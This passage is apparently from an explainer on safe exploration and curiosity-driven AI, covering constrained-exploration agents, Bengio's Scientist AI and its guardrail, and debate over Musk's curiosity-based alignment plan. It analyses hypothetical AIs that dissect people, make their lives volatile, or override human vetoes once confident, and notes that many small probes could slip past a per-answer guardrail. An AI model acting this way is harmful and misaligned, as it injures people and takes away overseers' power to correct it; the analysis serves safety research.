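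As the agent learns, it rules out models, and more plans pass the test. In a simplified example with drug doses, suppose the limit on harm is 1, the agent can measure harm exactly, and it knows that harm changes by at most 0.5 per unit of dose.

| Dose tested | Harm measured | Largest dose now allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| 3.6 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 4.8 | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| 5.4 | 0.9 | 5.6 |

If larger doses are more informative, the agent escalates step by step and approaches the limit without crossing it. Without the constraint, an information-gain objective would not make the escalation gradual. But if harm jumps between 4.8 and 5.4, the agent's assumption is wrong and the next test may cross the limit.

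As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their agent stays within the limit in every episode. Besides smoothness, they assume that the designer supplies a cost function and at least one policy already known to be safe. The limit applies to the average cost per episode, so if destroying a specimen has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.1, the agent may destroy an average of one specimen every ten episodes.

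In two simple simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, the agent explored for ten episodes without incurring any safety penalties. A version that planned with its best-guess model instead of the worst plausible one did incur penalties, and so did an explorer with no constraint. The safe agent's caution lowered its reward.

For harder tasks, in which a robot navigates by camera, As and colleagues used neural networks. A network with random starting weights contains no information about what is safe, so they first gave the agent 200,000 steps of practice without penalising unsafe behaviour. After that, the agent still broke the constraint sometimes, but far less than agents trained with rival methods. If unsafe behaviour could cause a death, this practice has to take place in a simulator or under close supervision.

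More recent methods keep the same basic design. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that enforces the constraint across a finite sample of plausible models, and reports tests in simulation and on real robots. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes an agent that switches to a known safe policy whenever an action could be unsafe according to its model, even if the action is harmless.

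These agents eventually stop expanding their safe sets. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) proves that the safe zone and the model improve each other until they reach an equilibrium. On standard control tasks, this took only a few rounds, with no violations. The agent never learns things that it could learn only by leaving the final safe zone.

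### A scientist that does not run its own experiments

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes separating understanding the world from acting on it. Its "Scientist AI" would generate theories to explain the data it receives and answer questions by averaging over those theories. It would have no goals in the world and keep no memory between questions.

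Science still needs experiments, and the proposal uses expected information gain to choose them. One network estimates how much each experiment would reveal about the competing theories. It learns from simulated cases in which the system picks an experiment, draws a theory from its current beliefs, and generates the result that theory predicts. A second network proposes experiments, favouring those with higher estimated gains. A guardrail screens out dangerous or unethical experiments, and people carry out the rest.

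The proposal therefore changes who acts, but it doesn't remove the incentive for invasive probes. In the specimen example, if the generator proposed probes in proportion to their gains of 2, 1 and 4 bits, it would suggest the scan first four times in seven. After the records and the interview, only the scan would offer any gain, so the generator would suggest nothing else. The specimen's survival depends on the guardrail and on the people in the laboratory.

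The guardrail is the same kind of AI, used to estimate the probability that an action will do harm. It blocks an action if that probability is too high under any plausible reading of the safety rules. If it is unclear whether "do not harm the animal" covers distress, the guardrail should block a distressing procedure without waiting for someone to settle the question.

According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build such a system, with $40 million from philanthropic backers. The system was still under construction in November 2026.

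LawZero's main result so far is theoretical. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) analyse the part of the system that predicts. It trains on a fixed dataset, and its training does not reward it for what happens after it answers. New observations can enter only a later training run, so the predictor gets no reward for influencing which data people collect. This removes the incentive that drives escalation in the agents discussed in earlier sections.

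They then bound the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar errors, and the factor by which training could increase that share. They argue that both are small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which training does not reward. But nobody can calculate either number directly, and the theory has not yet been tested.

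The bound also does not cover programs built around the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that separate, auditable code handles actions such as searching and using tools. A program that chose and ran experiments would need its own safety argument.

The guardrail in this version withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. (The odds are the probability that harm occurs divided by the probability that it doesn't.) With a threshold of 0.1, it would withhold an answer that raised the risk from one in ten thousand to two in ten thousand, but release one that raised it from 50% to 52%. It would also release fifty answers that each raised the log-odds by 0.09, though together they would multiply the odds of harm by 90. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and assume a separate limit on the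 total, which a real system would have to enforce. A long series of mild probes poses the same problem.

### Who decides which probes are unacceptable?

All these designs depend on a human judgement about harm. Mentee needs a mentor who already avoids harm, and ActSafe needs a cost function that counts it. Bengio and colleagues leave the definition of the harmful event to people, calling the choice a very difficult question that they do not resolve. *AI Safety* (2026), which places the Scientist AI within a larger system of safeguards, relies on safety thresholds that people set beforehand.

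Designers probably cannot list every unacceptable probe. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a foolproof specification might have to list an exponentially large number of behaviours. It recommends accepting a small risk instead, as aviation does by keeping catastrophic failures below one per billion flight hours, but adds that nobody can yet measure the risks of AI that precisely.

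Omissions from a list of banned probes matter more when the agent maximises information. If the designer bans the destructive scan but forgets to ban freezing the animal, and freezing it would reveal the last bit, the agent freezes it. A list of permitted probes is safer in this respect, because an omission from it only means that the agent learns less. Mentee in effect has such a list, since it explores only by doing what its mentor does. ActSafe starts with a list of permitted probes and extends it by itself, so it can add harmful probes if its cost function omits the harm they do. If that function assigns no cost to sedating an animal, the agent will treat sedation as safe from the start.

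A strict list of permitted measurements can leave some questions unanswered, and collecting more data by mild means does not always help. If records leave two causal directions equally likely and nobody may intervene, even an honest predictor will keep giving each a probability of 50%. That may be acceptable when no decision depends on the answer, or when a gentler instrument is likely to arrive soon. It is harder to accept when the question is which of two treatments saves lives, because patients may keep getting the worse one if nobody runs the experiment.

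## Would an AI that wanted to understand everything leave people alone?

Safe exploration protects people by limiting what a curious agent may do, but Elon Musk has proposed that curiosity itself could protect them. When he launched the AI company xAI in July 2023, Fortune (2023) reported his theory that a "maximally curious, maximally truthful" AI is probably the safest kind. He reasoned that to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He preferred this approach to programming morality into an AI. In remarks quoted by the blogger Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), Musk objected that somebody would have to choose whose morality to use, and that an AI taught one set of values might flip to the opposite set.

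Musk still holds this view. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops. He did not expect people to control an AI far more intelligent than they are, and he claimed only that such a mission improves the odds. In October he again named truth-seeking and curiosity as the key to alignment, according to an edited Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). He compared people's future to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watched from a distance. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says ‘people will find ways to be happy’* reports that he joked in the same interview, "I hope AI is nice to us."

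On 1 December 2026 he gave reasons that don't depend on curiosity. He argued that people are resilient, so they could serve as a safeguard if digital systems proved fragile, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (2026) reports. He also suggested that an AI's goal could be to maximise humanity's overall freedom of action, according to 虎嗅网's translation of that interview. An AI with this goal would have a reason to protect people even if it had no curiosity.

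The company's statements leave open who is supposed to do the understanding. *Understand the Universe*, the current page of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), describes AI that helps humanity understand. The 2026 stock-market filing of its parent company, SpaceX, quoted in TechRepublic's *Historic SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Starlink, AI, and Mars Ambitions*, describes a mission "to understand the true nature of the universe" without saying who should do the understanding. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that helping humanity understand requires people, while understanding the universe requires only some mind.

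Jürgen Schmidhuber, an early researcher on artificial curiosity, has similarly predicted that curious AIs would be fascinated by life, at least until they understand it. His prediction allows for saturation, whereas Musk's argument depends on people remaining informative indefinitely.

### More interesting than what?

An agent that maximises information compares people with everything else it could do with the same matter and energy. Suppose a region yields 1 bit a day as bare rock, 1,000 as a city, and 1,001 as something the AI would build in the city's place. The AI would replace the city, even though the city is far more interesting than the rock. Musk usually compares Earth with Mars, which he calls boring because it is mostly rocks. Patel raised the wider comparison with him, saying that people may be less interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into.

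Musk replied that an AI that removed humanity would gain only a tiny number of extra robots, all alike, and lose everything it could have learned by watching people.

This is a better argument than the one about rocks, because repeated observations have diminishing returns. If an AI studies one unknown quantity by observing many similar robots, adding one robot for every million it already observes gains it less than a millionth of a bit. It would gain more from almost anything it could still learn from people.

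However, the reply assumes that the extra robots are copies. Patel suggested that the AI could build a million different varieties, and Zvi asks why it wouldn't make its robots differ if it wants variety. Each new variety could reveal something new.

Diminishing returns also apply to studying people. Once an AI has studied a million of them, the next person adds less than a millionth of a bit about any quantity they share. An AI that wants to know how people work in general could therefore keep a sample of them and put the rest of the planet to other uses. It would have a reason to care about all eight billion only if it wanted to know about each person individually.

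Leaving Earth alone would also be a bigger sacrifice for an AI that has just started, when Earth is nearly everything available to it, than for one that has spread to many stars, when Earth is a tiny share of its resources. Musk's reply is therefore weakest in that early period, when the AI would be deciding what to do with Earth.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building a superintelligence would probably kill everyone, discuss the same hope in *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?* They expect that even an AI driven to seek interesting things would find better uses for our matter, perhaps building other minds to study. If it did find something like humans the most fascinating thing possible, they think the outcome would probably be horrible.

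Nobody can yet calculate which arrangement of matter a superintelligence would learn the most from. People might be the most informative arrangement, but the fact that they are more informative than rocks is only weak evidence for this.

### What could living people still reveal?

Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that an AI would find people interesting, but replies that many scientists are curious about fruit flies and the flies usually come to harm. He suggests that dissecting a few thousand people, then running simulations, could be a more efficient way to study humanity than leaving society intact. He also expects the AI's interest to run out. He notes that scientists have built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, and once they found out, they went back to other experiments, such as measuring how long rats struggle before drowning.

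Alexander therefore predicts both escalation and saturation, both of which harm people. The AI first turns them into specimens, and later takes Earth apart to build something like a particle accelerator.

His argument depends on where the remaining information is. The table gives the incentives of an AI that cares only about learning.

| What is still unknown about people | Reason to dissect them | Reason to keep them alive |
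|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because records reveal it all | None | None |
| Facts that only a destructive scan reveals | Yes | Only until the scan |
| Facts that only watching living people reveals | None | Yes, while it lasts |

A commenter on *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* points to the enormous amount of data people have already produced, including video of their mistakes, and suggests that an AI may need little exploration of its own. If an AI could learn that much from existing data, the case for dissection would be weaker. But this would weaken Musk's case equally, because an AI that can learn all about people from an archive doesn't need living people to study.

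Simulations can't completely replace people as a source of information. An ideal reasoner learns nothing by running a simulation, since the result follows from what it already knows. A real AI can learn from simulations because it can't work out every consequence of what it knows, but it still needs data from actual people to check the results. That gives it a reason to keep some people, though perhaps only as a test group.

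Chance events also affect history, so even a perfect scan of everybody alive today would give only the odds of what people will do in a century. An AI that wants to know what actually happens has to let it happen. Orseau and colleagues' knowledge-seeking agent would not want to know this for long, because it treats such randomness as noise. Musk's point about seeing where humanity goes therefore requires an AI that is curious about the course of events, and even then the events don't have to involve people.

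Zvi adds that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". Whether an AI would act on this depends on the exact reward. Suppose the AI gives even odds that people will settle another star, and the answer will become clear only in the hundredth year. Its certainty is the amount by which the entropy of its belief has fallen below 1 bit.

| Reward | Watch for a century | End humanity now |
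|---|---|---|
| Information gained | 1 bit | 0 |
| Certainty at the end | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Certainty, added up every year | 1 bit | 100 bits |

An AI that ended humanity would gain no information by doing so, because it would already know the result. Rewarding exact information gain therefore discourages this, while rewarding certainty encourages it. A chatbot that Wan and colleagues rewarded for certainty did something similar on a small scale when it pushed students who loved stories toward hands-on learning.

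### Keeping people unpredictable

Another argument for preservation is that an AI that wants to keep learning quickly would seek out complex systems it has trouble predicting, and would avoid destroying them. Living things fit that description better than lifeless ones, and intelligent beings fit it better still. In the earlier example of the specimen worth watching day after day, this incentive was enough to keep the animal alive for as long as watching it remained useful.

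The argument supports keeping people alive, but not leaving them alone. In the earlier example, an agent reads a person's stress level once a day, with a sensor whose noise has a variance of 1. The more the level changes from day to day, the more the agent learns from each reading.

| Variance of the daily change | Information per reading |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 bits |
| 4 | 1.27 bits |
| 16 | 2.08 bits |

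Doubling the typical size of the changes raises their variance from 1 to 4 and nearly doubles the AI's reward, so an AI that is rewarded for tracking people has an incentive to make their lives more volatile. Alexander raises the same concern when he suggests that an AI might find suffering more interesting than flourishing, or keep half of humanity miserable as a control group.

An agent that wants to learn rules has a different reason to interfere, because experiments can settle questions about cause and effect that observation can't. Once it knew the rules, it would stop experimenting and lose its reason to preserve its subjects.

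The incentive to preserve people also works only if the AI recognises it in time. The AI may do something irreversible before it learns how informative people are. Planning ahead helps only if it already gives some weight to the possibility that people are worth preserving.

### Which facts count as interesting?

Expected information gain counts every bit equally, but people are far more curious about some facts than others. To make an AI curious in the human sense, a designer would have to weight each fact by how interesting it is.

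Critics argue that no simple formula will supply those weights. People disagree about what is interesting, and their curiosity reflects what they value, so specifying human curiosity is about as hard as specifying human values. An AI that shared human curiosity might still be unsafe. Much fiction is about conflict and disaster, and an AI with its readers' tastes could find a peaceful and healthy society dull.

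Training adds a further difficulty. Alexander imagines developers who reward an AI for every action that looks curious. It explores jungles and sends probes to distant moons, and it passes every test. Several different goals would produce that behaviour:

- *Knowing the position and nature of every atom in the solar system.* The AI might later empty the solar system, because it can be certain about empty space.
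- *Knowing about things that already exist.* The AI might stop people from having children, since new people would only make its task more complicated.
- *Observing whatever is most complex, in a mathematical sense.* Random noise can score higher than people, so the AI might replace them with noise.

These are thought experiments, but agents rewarded for prediction error have gotten stuck on noise in practice. Exact information gain avoids both that problem and the shortcut of emptying the solar system, if the designer can define it correctly and get the AI to pursue it.

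Patel also objected that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union were good at finding the truth about nature, so being good at physics doesn't make someone care about people. Musk answered that scientists who can't escape a system do their work within it. He also argued that reality is the best test of an AI, because a rocket built on false physics blows up. Patel replied that an AI could be right about physics and still deceive people about what it had done. Musk agreed that developers need good ways to look inside an AI and trace its errors, and said his company was working on this.

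Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be curious, then tell it to stop if it began dissecting people. An AI built to be curious above all has no such reason to stop, so a mistake in choosing its goal may be permanent.

### An AI that calculates what is worth knowing

Musk and Alexander discuss an AI that values knowledge for its own sake. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence probably would not value knowledge this way. It would need to investigate the world, but it could decide what to investigate by calculating the value of information, which is the expected improvement in its decisions.

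They consider the objection that no calculation could reproduce the benefits of curiosity. A curious person might dig up an odd patch of ground for no reason and find treasure. They answer that an AI could study past cases in which useless-looking facts turned out to matter, and estimate how often this happens. It could then investigate every strange noise but dig up odd patches of ground only when doing so takes little effort. They think even an AI that started with a drive for curiosity might replace it with this more efficient method.

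Under this view, an AI stops probing when no further answer could improve its plans enough to justify the time and resources the probe would take. It may stop long before it understands people, because most facts about people make no difference to most goals. But it could also do great damage before it stops. In their example, an AI that wants tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies might spend its first million years using up one entire galaxy to try every plausible recipe. When the expected improvements became negligible, it would turn all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found.

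Giving up one galaxy to exploration loses a billionth of the total, so the search is worthwhile if it improves the rest of the cheesecake by more than about one part in a billion. Most of the damage comes afterwards, when the AI has stopped exploring and uses what it has learned. Once its questions were settled, such an AI would have no reason to keep people as a source of information, and saturation would end its experiments without making it harmless.

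Another commenter on *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, however, argues that the powerful AIs people build will have curiosity drives by default, because such drives are a very effective way to train them and an AI can't plan useful exploration until it is already good at planning. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some AIs may come to value exploration for its own sake, as humans did, but they expect the result to differ from human curiosity. The outcome for people would then depend on the arguments above.

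Today's systems don't settle the question. The language models that order medical tests are closer to the pattern Yudkowsky and Soares describe, but this reflects how developers train them and is weak evidence of how a superintelligence would behave.

### An AI that wants to learn what people value

The computer scientist Stuart Russell and others have proposed a kind of AI that tries to do what people want but is uncertain what that is. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to ask questions and to let people stop it, because it can learn about their values from their objections.

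Suppose the AI has a plan that is worth +10 if people would approve of it on reflection and −10 if they would not, and it is 60% confident that they would. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average. Letting people veto the plan is worth 6 if they always judge correctly, since they would stop it only when it was bad.

Yudkowsky calls the weakness of this scheme the problem of fully updated deference. Once the AI has learned all it can about people's values, it has no uncertainty left for their objections to reduce. For example, if people veto every bad plan and mistakenly veto 5% of good ones, the AI can use Bayes' rule to work out how likely a vetoed plan is to be good.

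| Confidence before the veto | Confidence after the veto | What the AI prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7% | Stop |
| 90% | 31% | Stop |
| 99% | 83% | Continue |
| 99.9% | 98% | Continue |

Above about 95% confidence, the AI concludes that a veto is more likely to be a mistake than a warning, and it prefers to go ahead. Saturation threatens people in this case because the AI stops giving weight to their objections, whereas with Musk's curious AI the threat is that it loses interest in them.

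If the AI is right about what people value, overriding a mistaken veto does them good. But if its hypotheses don't include what people really want, more evidence will make it surer of the closest wrong answer, and people will be least able to correct it when it most needs correcting.

Such an AI values information only for improving its decisions. Here, even perfect knowledge of people's values would raise the value of its plan only from 5.7, with the imperfect veto, to 6. If getting that knowledge meant killing someone to examine their brain, and the death counted as a loss of 1,000, the gain of 0.3 would not justify it. But if the plan affects eight billion people and the gain applies to each of them, the same knowledge is worth 2.4 billion, and an AI that simply added up gains and losses would accept the death.

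There are good replies to this. One of the easiest facts to learn about human values is that people do not want their brains cut open, and an AI could learn it from books before it was able to dissect anyone. Many people also believe that it is wrong to kill one person for the benefit of others, so an AI that took seriously the possibility that they are right would not just add up the benefits and harms. And dissection would be useful only if it revealed something that questions, behaviour, writings and harmless scans could not, which seems unlikely for values that many people share.

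The replies are less reassuring about intrusions that do no physical harm. An AI that wanted to serve people well might read their messages or monitor them constantly if it concluded that the benefit to them outweighed how much they would mind. Because people's values change, its knowledge of those values would never be completely up to date. This helps keep it willing to listen to objections, but also gives it a continuing reason to measure people.

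### Would a small penalty for harm be enough?

Alexander's prediction is about an AI whose only goal is curiosity. He says understanding the universe would be an admirable goal as long as it isn't the whole strategy, so suppose the AI also loses some reward for each person it kills.

If a harmless method is just as informative as dissection, even a tiny penalty for harm will make an agent choose the harmless one. Better instruments could therefore make a small amount of concern for people enough to prevent such harm.

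If the AI can get the information only by dissecting people, a small penalty for each death limits the number of deaths but doesn't prevent them. Suppose each dissection gives a noisy reading of a million features of human biology, and the AI's initial uncertainty about each feature equals the noise in one reading. The first dissection yields 500,000 bits, and after $n$ dissections the next one yields about $720{,}000/n$ bits. The AI continues until the next dissection is worth less than the penalty.

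| Penalty per death | People dissected |
|---|---|
| 1 bit | about 720,000 |
| 100 bits | about 7,200 |
| 10,000 bits | about 70 |
| More than 500,000 bits | none |

With a penalty of 100 bits, the total is close to Alexander's few thousand people. The numbers depend on the assumptions, but in general the penalty saves everyone only if it exceeds what the AI could learn from the first person.

A small concern for people helps Musk's argument more. If Earth really is a negligible share of what the AI could use, the AI would give up almost nothing by sparing it, so a slight preference for keeping humanity could be enough even if the AI no longer found people interesting.

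The AI's exact preferences would still matter. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI that wanted to preserve its own history might keep human brains in storage, or just a digital record of how our atoms were arranged. An AI that wanted the species to survive could keep a small captive population. The AI would need to care specifically about people living as they choose for them to go on doing so. Maximising human freedom, which Musk suggested in December, comes closer to that goal than curiosity does.
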